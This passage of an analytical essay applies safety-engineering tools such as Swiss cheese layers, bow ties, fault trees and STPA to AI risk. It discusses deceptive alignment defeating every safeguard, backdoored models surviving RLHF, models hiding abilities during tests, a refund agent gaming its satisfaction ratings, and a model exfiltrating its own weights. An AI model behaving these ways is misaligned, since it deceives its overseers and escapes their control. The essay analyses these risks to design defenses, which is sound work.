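This assumes that every case has to pass every layer. Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests does little if the system forms a harmful plan that nobody requested. Only the conscience and the watchdogs can stop such a plan, so 1 in 100 gets through.

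The calculation also assumes that a case that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. This is doubtful, because the first layer removes the easy cases and leaves the hard ones. A watchdog that catches 90% of all bad behavior may catch a much smaller share of what reaches it.

Suppose that 20 cases in every 1,000 defeat all three layers, and that each layer still misses 100 in 1,000 overall. Each layer then misses 80 of the other 980 cases, or about 8.2%. If the layers fail independently on those, the chance that one of them gets past all three is 0.082³, which comes to about half a case in 980. Altogether about 20.5 cases in 1,000 get through:

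$$0.02 + 0.98 \times \left(\frac{0.10-0.02}{0.98}\right)^3 \approx 0.0205$$

This is 1 case in 49, or 1.7 nines. A shared hole that covers only 2% of cases has made the system about twenty times less safe than the simple multiplication suggests. More layers of the same kind barely help:

| Layers, each missing 10% | Gets through if failures are independent | Gets through if 2% of cases defeat every layer |
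|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% (1 nine) | 10% (1 nine) |
| 2 | 1% (2 nines) | 2.65% (1.6 nines) |
| 3 | 0.1% (3 nines) | 2.05% (1.7 nines) |
| 4 | 0.01% (4 nines) | 2.00% (1.7 nines) |

A fourth layer that catches 90% of cases but shares the hole leaves the overall miss rate at 1 in 50. A much cruder fourth layer would do better if it did not share the hole. If it missed half of all cases, including half of the hard ones, it would cut the rate to about 1 in 97.

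Engineers cannot tell the two situations apart by testing the layers one at a time, because each layer misses 10% in both. They have to run the same cases through the whole stack. With 1,000 cases, about one should get through if the layers are independent and about twenty if they share the hole, provided the test cases resemble the ones the system will meet.

### Do alignment techniques share their holes?

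The calculation requires an estimate of how often the layers fail together, and nobody has one for alignment methods. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai took a first step in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025) by asking which of these methods would fail under the same conditions. They start with two extremes. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

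They compare seven techniques:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model toward answers that they rate highly.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF): an AI system does the rating, guided by written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalization*: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will outperform its teacher.
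- *Debate*: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
- *Scientist AI*: a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker AI systems, and the combined result trains a stronger one.

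For each technique they ask whether seven conditions could defeat it. The technique may cost so much that developers won't use it (the "safety tax"). AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Systems may learn early in their development to fake agreement with human goals ("deceptive alignment"). Several systems may collude. Narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, may make a model behave badly in many other areas ("emergent misalignment"). Judging an answer may be no easier than producing one. Good behavior learned in training may not carry over to new situations.

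| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
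| Scientist AI | yes | yes | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique. The entries follow Dung and Mai's discussion, which differs from their summary chart in three places. The chart shows iterated amplification as safe from both deception and collusion, and it leaves open whether capability jumps would defeat Scientist AI.

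The three techniques with a low safety tax, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, share five of the seven weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to developers applying all three to models that have already learned most of their abilities from huge amounts of text. Stacking them therefore resembles the right-hand column of the arithmetic more than the middle one. The two techniques with a high safety tax, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, avoid most of the weaknesses of the other three. But if the tax keeps developers from using a technique, its slice is missing from the stack. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less competition, might be willing to accept the tax.

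Debate and representation engineering are the most interesting pair because the only weakness they clearly share is poor generalization from training, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. Nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice or whether the two can be combined. Dung and Mai warn that some techniques may not be compatible at all. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and its good behavior in the same process, but developers do not train current models that way.

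Dung and Mai reached these judgments by argument and call them highly exploratory. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so it might stand for 1% or 50%. They also chose conditions that could affect many kinds of technique, which makes the overlap look larger than it is. They set aside conditions specific to one technique, such as the possibility that falsehoods are as easy to defend in a debate as truths. And they left out monitoring and safety testing, the slices most likely to differ from training methods.

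Still, an experiment they cite shows a hole of this kind. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues studied models with a hidden "backdoor" that made them misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training, used together, could fail to remove it.

Many of these weaknesses are also facts about the world that hold in every case or in none, so the 2% is the chance that the weakness exists at all, rather than the share of cases it affects. Suppose there is a 2% chance that AI systems learn to deceive early and that this defeats every layer at once. On average 1 case in 49 still gets through, but developers would most likely see about 1 failure in 1,800 cases and feel reassured, rather than see a steady stream of failures they could study. If the systems did learn to deceive, every case would get through, but the early results might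 look just as good because the systems would be deceiving their testers.

### Hazards that look for the holes

The cases so far, such as a distracted nurse or a leaking valve, have happened by chance. The holes in Reason's model line up "momentarily", and a chance hazard gets through only if it happens to occur then. A burglar can wait for the right moment and look for a way in by trying the windows, so it is little comfort to the owner that 99.9% of the walls and windows are solid.

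If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through three layers, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 3,000 attempts raise that chance to 95%. Real attackers also learn from their failures. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 30 tries. When one person finds a way past a safeguard, others can use it against every copy of the same software. The risk then depends on whether any path through the layers exists and how much work it takes to find, so the share of cases that gets through is no longer a good measure of it.

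A miss rate of 10% on ordinary test requests is a poor guide to how often a safeguard will miss requests designed to get past it. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability without considering who turns it, but a safeguard's reliability against an opponent depends on the opponent's skill, patience and number of attempts.

A capable AI system with goals of its own would be a harder case, because it would be inside the defenses. If it behaved well whenever it thought its developers were watching, evaluators would overestimate how well every layer worked. Unlike an outside attack, this would corrupt the measurements as well as the defenses. Dung and Mai describe the evidence for deceptive alignment as tentative, so how often this would happen is unknown.

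Layers still help against an attacker who searches for holes. Each layer slows the attacker and makes the attack easier to notice, and defenders who notice the attempts can repair one hole before the attacker finds the next. A layer that records attempts and alerts somebody who can act may therefore be more useful than another filter that scores better on a fixed test.

According to Dung and Mai, Google DeepMind explicitly appeals to defense in depth when discussing misuse, where people are trying to get around the safeguards. OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its approach to safety. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argues that work on understanding the insides of models is best seen as one layer among several. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs", which is a reason to use several.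 These sources support using more than one safeguard, but they don't show how reliable the combined safeguards are.

### A diagram for communication

Nancy Leveson is the model's best-known critic. In her lecture slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, she treats cheese slices, bow ties and dominoes as different ways of drawing accidents as chains of events. The dominoes come from H. W. Heinrich, who compared the causes of an injury to a row of them in the 1930s. In a separate passage quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, Leveson criticizes the Swiss cheese model more specifically for assuming that barriers are independent and for leaving it partly to chance whether the holes line up.

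Hopkins, a sociologist of industrial accidents, thinks the comparison with dominoes is wrong because the second barrier normally stops the accident when the first fails, whereas one falling domino brings down the rest. Each failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, so investigators can ask of each one whether the accident would have happened without it. He seems to be right about this. He concedes in a footnote, though, that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but adds that this is not the model's fault. That is a fair defense of Reason, whose latent conditions help to explain why barriers fail together, but multiplying the failure rates still assumes that the barriers fail independently.

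Other reviewers place the model in the middle of a historical sequence. Qureshi (2008), in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems*, calls it "epidemiological" because it explains accidents much as doctors explain disease, by a combination of visible and hidden factors. He considers it a major advance on the domino model, but still inadequate for systems in which people and machines keep reacting to each other.

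Reason accepted part of the criticism. In 1997 he worried that investigators might have gone too far in searching for causes remote from the accident. In 2006 he reassessed the model with two colleagues for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. He admitted that no experiment could refute it and wrote that "it was never intended to be a scientific model on that level". Two years later he said that practical usefulness mattered more to him than finding the one correct view of accidents.

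Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model because a regulator, an engineer and a nurse can all look at the picture and talk about the same thing, and because it has helped to shift attention from the person who slipped to the organization around them. But people may not all read the picture the same way. In a 2005 survey described by Larouzee and Le Coze, Thomas Perneger showed the diagram without any text to health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Most knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure, but only about half understood that the arrow was a path toward an accident, and 30% recognized an active error as one of the holes. Most thought that fixing a hole would improve safety, but few chose adding a barrier, which is the main lesson AI researchers take from the picture.

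Hendrycks has a similar problem, because he reports that safety engineers consider such models outdated but uses the Swiss cheese model to plan for emergent capabilities, abilities that appear unexpectedly as developers build larger AI systems. He suggests that developers could scale up gradually, with perhaps three times the computing power of the previous training run instead of ten. They could also screen each model for hazardous abilities, release it to a few users at first, and monitor it afterwards for anomalies. He expects many such defenses to add "many nines of reliability".

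Each of these precautions is sensible, and the picture is a good way to remember them. The nines are harder to justify because the precautions can fail together. All four depend on somebody recognizing a dangerous ability when it appears. A smaller step in scale helps only if the developers examine the model before taking the next one, and a limited release helps only if they know what to look for among the first users. If the screening team has never thought of a particular ability, the monitoring team, which may well use the same list, will probably miss it too. Reason would have looked for the cause in how the list was made, including who wrote it and how much time they had.

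## Bow-tie diagrams and fault trees

The Swiss cheese picture puts every defense in one row. A bow-tie diagram sorts defenses by whether they act before or after the *top event*, the moment when people lose control of a hazard. Causes fan in from the left and consequences fan out to the right, which gives the diagram its shape. A guide for the chemical and oil industries, CCPS and EI's *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, traces the method to lecture notes from the chemical company ICI and names Shell as the first major company to adopt it fully. (CCPS is the Center for Chemical Process Safety, and EI is the Energy Institute.)

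### Drawing a bow tie

In a bow-tie diagram for a restaurant's deep fryer, the hazard is the hot oil and the top event is the oil catching fire. The safety engineer lists the *threats* on the left. In a bow tie, a threat is anything that could cause the top event, such as a stuck thermostat, although Hendrycks uses the word only for malicious hazards. The consequences, such as a burned cook or a gutted building, go on the right.

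The engineer then places barriers on each path. On the path from the stuck thermostat to the fire, a cutoff switch turns the fryer off if the oil gets too hot. On the path from a splash of oil to the fire, a metal guard surrounds the gas burner. On the other side of the diagram, a fire blanket protects the cook and sprinklers protect the building.

The last step is to ask what could weaken each barrier. For example, grease may jam the cutoff switch. CCPS and EI call this a *degradation factor*, and they would call the yearly service that removes the grease a *degradation control*. On the diagram, the service belongs beside the switch rather than on the main path, since cleaning does not stop a fire. CCPS and EI warn that drawing too many barriers, including controls that are not really barriers, can create a false sense of security. Overlooking a common cause, such as a budget cut that delays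 maintenance on several barriers at once, can do the same.

Hendrycks's examples stop before this last step. For a rock climber, he puts a fall in the center of the diagram, chalk for better grip on the left, and a cushioned floor on the right. This version is easy to learn, but students who use it might never ask who checks the safeguards.

### Fault trees and FMEA

Engineers use fault trees to show how causes combine, which a bow tie does not do. Bell Labs used the method in 1961 to analyze the Minuteman missile. Engineers start from the top event, ask what would be enough to cause it, and repeat the question for each answer. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, as when a pump stops because of either a mechanical or an electrical failure. An AND gate means that all of them are necessary, as in Hendrycks's example of a fire, which needs fuel, oxygen and heat.

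If the events are independent, their probabilities combine as follows:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B), \qquad P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the fryer's thermostat sticks in 1 year out of 10 and that the cutoff switch fails 1 time in 50 when that happens. A fire by this route requires both failures, so its chance is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.002 a year. If oil also splashes toward the burner in 1 year out of 20 and the guard fails to stop it 1 time in 50, this second route has a chance of 0.001 a year. Either route is enough to start a fire, so the total is 0.002 + 0.001 − 0.000002, or about 3 in 1,000 a year.

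Each route is a *minimal cut set*, a combination of events that together cause the top event, with none that could be left out. Suppose that in 1 year out of 100 the manager skips the yearly service and grease jams both the thermostat and the switch. This single event is a cut set by itself, and it raises the chance of a fire to about 13 in 1,000, more than four times the earlier figure. Short cut sets show engineers where a system is weakest, but the engineers will miss this one if they don't think of the grease.

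The slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give a real example of such an omission. A 1983 fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system left out the possibility that the controller would never notice an alert. Numerical forecasts can also be badly wrong. Boeing forecast that the lithium batteries on its 787 would cause no fires within 10 million flight hours, but two occurred within the first 52,000.

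Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the 2022 course taught, works in the opposite direction, from the possible failures of each component to their effects. In one example from the slides, a crane's hoist motor stops because of defective bearings, the brake holds the hoist still, and the load hangs where it is. FMEA suits standard machinery whose failures are well known. Because engineers using it consider one failure at a time, they would not examine what happens if the thermostat and the switch both fail.

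Ranking failures by multiplying their ratings can put them in the wrong order. The MIT slides describe three events with chances of 20%, 10% and 3% and severity ranks of 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying gives 0.20, 0.20 and 0.12, so the third event looks least important. But severity ranks show only which event is worse, not by how much. If the actual harms are 0, 1 and 7, the products are 0, 0.10 and 0.21, and the third event looks most important.

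This matters for AI because a scale of ranks compresses the worst outcomes most. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply FMEA to reinforcement learning from human feedback, with deceptive alignment as the failure mode. They rate its severity as catastrophic, its probability as low but not zero, and the chance of detecting it as extremely low. They conclude that it deserves a large investment in further analysis and mitigation. That seems right, but the reason is the severity and the poor detection, since a "low" probability could be anything from one in ten to one in a million.

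### The textbook's bow tie for proxy gaming

Hendrycks draws a bow tie for proxy gaming, his example of an AI system exploiting an imperfect measure:

| Preventative measures | Top event | Protective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Control drives such as power-seeking, for example by giving the system fewer resources | The AI games its proxy goal in a counterproductive way | Improve anomaly detection, so that operators notice the gaming early and limit the damage |

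The start of this top event is hard to pinpoint. Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent to get high satisfaction ratings, and the agent learns that customers who receive refunds rate it highly. After release, it gives refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them. The gaming might have begun during training, with the first improper refund, or when the losses became large enough to count as counterproductive. If it began during training, every test before release is a recovery measure, whereas if it began with the large losses, even an alarm triggered by the hundredth improper refund is prevention.

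*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds the same difficulty in frontier AI safety generally, where it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify, and whether a misspecified goal becomes one only once the damage reaches billions of dollars. For the refund agent, a better top event would be "the agent issues a refund that company policy forbids", because an auditor could identify when it happened. However, this bow tie would cover only one kind of gaming, and the company would need others for the other kinds.

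The placement of anomaly detection is also open to dispute. An oil and gas engineer who took the 2022 course made this his main objection to its bow tie, which also had monitoring on the right. In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, he argues that detection does not make the consequences any milder. A wet-floor alarm does nothing for someone who has already fallen, but it can warn others to walk around the patch or prompt somebody to mop it. Thomas Woodside, who helped to create the course, replied that anomaly detection could also recognize situations where an AI system would be dangerous and stop people from using it there. This is a fair point about the value of detection, but the use he describes is prevention, which supports the engineer's view that detection belongs on the left.

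The textbook's own definitions also point to the left. Hendrycks says that monitoring reduces exposure, and that measures which reduce exposure are preventative.

Detection can belong on either side of the diagram, depending on whether it comes before or after the top event and what people do in response. The engineer therefore goes too far when he says that no detection reduces the consequences. A smoke alarm goes off after the fire has started and saves lives because people leave. For the refund agent, a check that blocks a suspicious refund goes on the left, and a weekly audit that finds bad refunds and recovers the money goes on the right.

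Asking what weakens the detector reveals a more serious problem. An anomaly detector looks for departures from normal behavior, so if the agent learned to game its ratings in training and has issued improper refunds since its first day, the detector may find nothing unusual. The company would need to compare the refunds with its policy instead of with the agent's past behavior.

### A bow tie for escaped model weights

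Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow tie for the most serious case, with "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent" in the center. The threats include deceptive alignment and rapid self-improvement, and the preventive barriers include red teaming, limits on computing power, and interpretability tools. They put an internationally coordinated shutdown, incident response, and human oversight on the right. Human oversight is oddly placed there, because people who have lost effective control of an agent can no longer do much to oversee it.

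A narrower top event avoids this confusion: a copy of the model's weights leaves the developer's control. It happens at a definite moment, and an outsider, an employee or the model itself could cause it. An illustrative left side might look like this:

| Threat | Prevention barriers | What could weaken them |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker uses an engineer's stolen password | Physical security keys; a cap on data leaving the servers | The company exempts a rushed project from the rules |
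| An employee copies the weights | Approval by two people; the same cap | Approvers sign without reading the request |
| The model, working as an agent, sends out its own weights | No permission to read the weight files; the same cap | Engineers widen the agent's access to save time |

The cap on outgoing data appears in all three rows, but it is a single barrier. If an engineer raises it to move a large dataset, all three paths lose that barrier at once. Deadline pressure could also weaken every other barrier in the table.

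The right side is much thinner:

| Consequence | Mitigation barriers | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks | Warn likely targets and help them to repair weaknesses | Many targets will be slow to act |
| A competitor builds on the stolen model | Lawsuits or sanctions | Somebody has to identify the thief |
| A copy runs without any supervision | Ask the hosting company to shut it down | Further copies may be running elsewhere |

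These measures reduce the harm, but the developer cannot recall a stolen copy or a published one. A kitchen can reopen after a fire, whereas after a theft the hazard stays out of control. The engineer who reviewed the course drew the same conclusion about extinction. He thought the right side of a bow tie for extinction would have nothing meaningful on it.

A designer can make the right side look fuller by choosing an earlier top event. If the center is "an intruder reaches the server that holds the weights", the cap on outgoing data and disconnecting the server both become recovery barriers. The company is no safer, because the same barriers have only moved from the left side of the diagram to the right. The earlier event is still useful, because it gives the security team a reason to practice cutting the connection while there is time. When an outcome is irreversible, safety depends on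 how many barriers come before the step that nobody can undo. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that severe consequences that are hard to reverse require evaluation before deployment and a retained means of intervention.

CCPS and EI reject the criticism that bow ties reduce accidents to chains of events. They say that a bow tie makes no assumption about how barriers fail and can draw on nonlinear analyses. An analyst can indeed write "deadline pressure" beside every barrier, but the diagram does not require it, and an analyst who fills in one path at a time can easily miss a cause common to all of them.

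### Risk modeling for frontier AI

Developers of AI agents used bow-tie diagrams in the interview study *The Perils of Agency* (2026). Each developer chose a risk they had tried to reduce, put it in the center of the diagram, and filled in the causes, controls and consequences.

Touzet and colleagues want developers to go much further. They define risk modeling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each one is. They complain that AI developers mostly do neither and instead measure what models can do. Those measurements are only part of a risk model, because the harm also depends on who uses the AI and how well its targets are defended. In one arrangement they propose, regulators would require developers to build risk models and keep them up to date, and independent experts would audit them. Regulators would then compare the results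 with preset limits before allowing deployment.

Their fault-tree example doesn't make clear how its AND and OR conditions combine. The top event is an AI disinformation campaign that destabilizes an election. The suggested branches are that AI produces convincing fakes AND human oversight misses them OR targeted messages deliver them to persuadable voters OR a platform's algorithms amplify them. Suppose these four events are independent and have chances of 50%, 40%, 30% and 60%. Read literally, with the AND applied first, the tree gives the campaign a 78% chance of success, because amplification alone would be enough. If the campaign needs fakes that get past oversight and at least one of the two ways to spread them, the chance is 14%. The example is only a sketch in a table, but an auditor would have to settle how the conditions combine before discussing the numbers.

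Most of the numbers would have to come from experts, because there is little historical data. Touzet and colleagues recommend formal procedures for questioning them, with training in how to estimate probabilities. They cite Murray (2025), who showed cybersecurity experts the hardest tasks a language model could solve and asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. Analysts would enter ranges instead of single figures, run thousands of simulated cases and revise the estimates as new test results arrived. They could represent dependence between events with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of one event changes with another. In the kitchen example, a skipped service would raise the chance of both a stuck thermostat and a jammed switch.

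These methods organize expert opinion, but they cannot make up for what the experts don't know. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios or comparing their importance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that existing techniques for identifying risks do not capture complex interactions and unknown risks well. Touzet and colleagues expect risk modeling to become harder if AI systems routinely hide their abilities during tests. Risk modeling still seems worth doing, mainly because it exposes assumptions, but the order of the scenarios deserves more trust than the percentages.

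Other industries do not rely on probabilities alone. Nuclear regulators require proof that a reactor can survive a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, even if a safety system fails at the same time. Operators also estimate the probabilities of thousands of accident sequences. The US Navy's submarine safety program refuses to certify submarines on the basis of probabilistic assessments, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues conclude that some AI harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero", and call for research into AI systems that developers can prove safe. Their case for combining proofs with probability estimates is convincing, but these industries do not reduce the probability of disaster to zero, since a reactor that can survive every listed accident may still melt down in one that nobody listed.

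Developers' frameworks contain only parts of such a model. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both referred to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case needs only enough evidence to support its claim, so its writers may never list the ways the system could fail. A risk model could provide that list.

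One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes closer to a fault tree. The developer starts from catastrophic outcomes, maps the causal pathways that could lead to them and describes threat scenarios. It then sets its risk thresholds by how far its AI would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. This test could miss a large increase in risk. Suppose an attack requires three steps, and a model raises the attackers' chance of completing the hardest one from 1% to 10% without affecting the other two. The attackers could have succeeded without the model, so it does not uniquely enable the attack, but it makes the attack ten times as likely to work.

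## STAMP and STPA: accidents as failures of control

One day, passengers with rental cars could not drive off the ferries that serve the islands of coastal Washington state, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as a parked car does on a moving ferry. Leveson and Thomas (2018) tell this story in *STPA Handbook* and ask which part of the car failed. The device and the ferry had both worked as their designers intended.

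A fault tree would probably miss this accident, because analysts usually build one by asking which parts could break. Analysts using STAMP, Leveson's accident model, start by asking what should have kept the system within safe limits and why it did not. STPA is the method for analyzing a system this way before an accident happens.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The standard example, which Hendrycks also uses, is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed on Mars in December 1999. Its software was meant to shut down the engines slowing its descent when sensors in its legs detected touchdown. But when the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors sent false signals. The software treated these as a touchdown and cut the engines about 40 meters above the surface. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*, the lander would have hit the ground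 at about 50 miles an hour.

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls this a *component interaction accident*. Engineers say a part has failed when it does not meet its requirements. The false signals were normal for those legs, and the software met its requirement to stop the engines when a signal came from the legs. By that definition neither the legs nor the software failed, and the crash would have happened in the same way with perfect copies of the same parts.

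Leveson and Thomas trace the gap to two decisions that were each sensible on their own. The software's requirements did not mention the false signals, perhaps because the software should not have been running when the legs unfolded. The software engineers had decided to start it early to spread the processor's work more evenly.

The example is less clear-cut than the textbooks suggest. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the review board found "compelling evidence" of an early shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it and could not rule out other causes. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) also lists missing computer code and inadequate testing among the causes, and most people would call a missing line of code a failure. Leveson would answer that the programmers met the requirements they received, so the fault lay in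 how the engineers had specified the system. That seems right, but it means the claim that "no component failed" depends partly on how failure is defined. The claim is useful because it moves attention from the software to the people who decided what it should do.

STAMP can also include causes that are not events. The outside panel that investigated the lost Mars missions estimated that they were underfunded by about 30%. An investigator who models an accident as a chain of events has no obvious place to include underfunding.

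### Feedback loops and distant causes

Hendrycks gives two more reasons to distrust chains. One is that causes can be circular. His example is an AI system that ranks advertisements and learns how relevant they are from how many clicks they get. People click more on whatever is at the top. If the system underestimates that effect, it may keep a poor advertisement at the top because of clicks that the position produced. The ranking and the clicks cause each other, so the chain has no natural first link.

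A flight simulator at the University of Graz is a similar example that involves people. Its brake pedals often break, although the same pedals in the real aircraft don't. Leveson and Thomas report that the cause was missing feedback. An aircraft's nose dips slightly when it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out. Without that cue, the pilots braked for longer and pressed harder than they needed to. An engineer who studied only the pedals would have missed this and bought stronger ones.

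The other reason is that the most important cause may be far removed from the accident. Leveson adds that whoever draws the chain has to decide where it starts and how its links connect, and there is no rule for either choice. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia. The pilot asked for clearance to take the "Rozo" approach and then typed "R" into the flight computer. "R" was the symbol for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned toward mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven ways to explain why the pilot typed "R" after asking for "Rozo". They include a rushed pilot, a chart that labeled the beacon "R" when the computer needed "ROZO", an airline that had not warned its crews about duplicate names, and the lack of a worldwide standard. All seven are plausible, and an investigator who stops at the pilot's error won't examine the charts.

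The choice can lead to deaths. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, severing control cables. The pilot, who had taught himself to steer with the engines alone, landed the plane. Investigators recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it shut. In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The US regulator ordered changes that removed the hazard only after this second accident.

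This argument works better against bad investigations than against chains themselves. An analyst could write all seven explanations beside the link, and Leveson grants that breaking the chain works well for simple physical failures, such as a corroding tank. But an analyst can also stop the chain at the first person who is convenient to blame, and the diagram will still look complete.

### What STAMP puts in place of the chain

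Leveson treats safety as a control problem. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing adequately enforced the limits that keep a system safe. When a part breaks, the analyst asks why the design, maintenance or manufacturing allowed it to cause harm.

A *safety constraint* is one of those limits. The lander, for example, must not hit the ground with more than a certain force. Constraints can conflict. Train doors must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency, so someone has to decide which constraint takes priority and when.

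Engineers can enforce a constraint passively or actively. Suppose a door covers a high-voltage outlet. A passive control runs the circuit through the door itself, so opening the door cuts the power. An active control needs a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to send a command that cuts the power in time. Active controls are more flexible, but they can fail in more ways.

The *control structure* is the hierarchy of people, organizations and machines that enforce the constraints. Each level limits what the level below may do and receives information back about whether the limits are holding. In Ontario's public water supply, for example, the province sets up and oversees the regulators, and the local utilities add chlorine to the water. A utility can measure the leftover chlorine to learn quickly whether something may be wrong. Testing samples for bacteria is more accurate but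 slower. If the information comes too late, a correct order may do no good. Leveson stresses that control need not mean strict orders from above, since a company can also control behavior through shared goals or its culture.

A *process model* is a controller's representation of the thing it controls. For a thermostat, it is little more than the current temperature, the target and a rule about how heating changes the temperature, while for a person it is a set of beliefs. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge believing that the bow doors were shut. He could not see them from the wheelhouse, no indicator light showed their position, and the crew member responsible for closing them was asleep. The ferry capsized, killing 193 people. In the Mars lander, the software had recorded a touchdown that had not happened.

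Leveson applies the same idea to the people who build systems. The US military lost a Milstar satellite because of a typing error in a file that the launch rocket's software used for steering. Each developer thought somebody else was testing the software with the real file, but nobody was. The developers had a wrong model of their own testing, though not necessarily of the satellite.

### What the textbook keeps and changes

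Hendrycks conveys the central idea of STAMP in about two pages. He explains that safety emerges from the whole system, that each level places constraints on the one below, and that operators need accurate process models. He lists four aspects to model, whereas Leveson names three basic concepts. He adds the surrounding culture and politics, and how a safety structure decays over time. Leveson discusses both, so the difference is mostly in how the material is arranged.

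Two of Hendrycks's other changes matter more. In one, he describes the safety constraints as "the set of unsafe conditions which must be avoided". In Leveson's terms, those conditions are hazards, and a constraint is what the system must do to avoid them. The difference matters because a constraint such as "the public must not drink contaminated water" is useful only when somebody has to enforce it, and a list of unsafe conditions doesn't assign that responsibility to anyone.

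He also includes a table that contrasts old assumptions about accidents with new ones. One of the new ones is that high reliability is not sufficient for safety. Leveson writes that it is "neither necessary nor sufficient". He leaves out the point that high reliability is not necessary, which the Carnegie Mellon course does teach. That point is the more hopeful one for AI, because nobody knows how to make a language model as reliable as an aircraft part.

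Hendrycks also makes a smaller mistake about the Mars lander. He writes that the sensors interpreted the unfolding of the legs as a landing, but in Leveson's account the software did. The software was the controller, so the false model was there. The textbook covers STPA in only two sentences. It mentions identifying hazards and building a control structure, but omits the most distinctive step, the search for unsafe control actions.

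### The four steps, applied to a refund agent

Leveson's 2011 book describes STPA as two main steps that follow some preparation. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) includes the preparation and lists four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. The customer-service agent from the bow-tie example, which gives improper refunds because they raise its satisfaction ratings, can illustrate all four.

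**Losses and hazards.** A *loss* is anything that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, including lost money or privacy. Here the company could pay out money it does not owe, or customers could fail to get money they are owed. *Hazards* are states of the system that could lead to a loss, and the analyst chooses ones the company can act on. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) compares this to a roofing firm that can fence the roof it is repairing but not the neighbor's.

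The refund system has two hazards: paying refunds that the company's policy forbids, and refusing refunds that the policy requires. Inverting these hazards gives two constraints. Like the rules for the train doors, the constraints are in tension, because a company could easily satisfy either one by ignoring the other.

**The control structure.** Analysts usually draw this as boxes joined by arrows, with commands going down and feedback coming up. In words, it looks like this:

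| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Support manager | Sets the refund policy | Monthly accounts |
| Support manager | AI agent | Writes its instructions; pauses or restores its power to refund | Satisfaction ratings |
| AI agent | Payment software | Requests a refund | Confirmation of payment |
| Payment software | Company bank account | Sends the money | Account balance |

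The last column already shows a problem. Nothing in it tells anyone whether a refund followed the policy.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each control action in turn and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. A controller might not take the action when safety requires it, might take it when it causes a hazard, might take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or might stop it too soon or continue it too long. For "the manager pauses refunds", the four might be:

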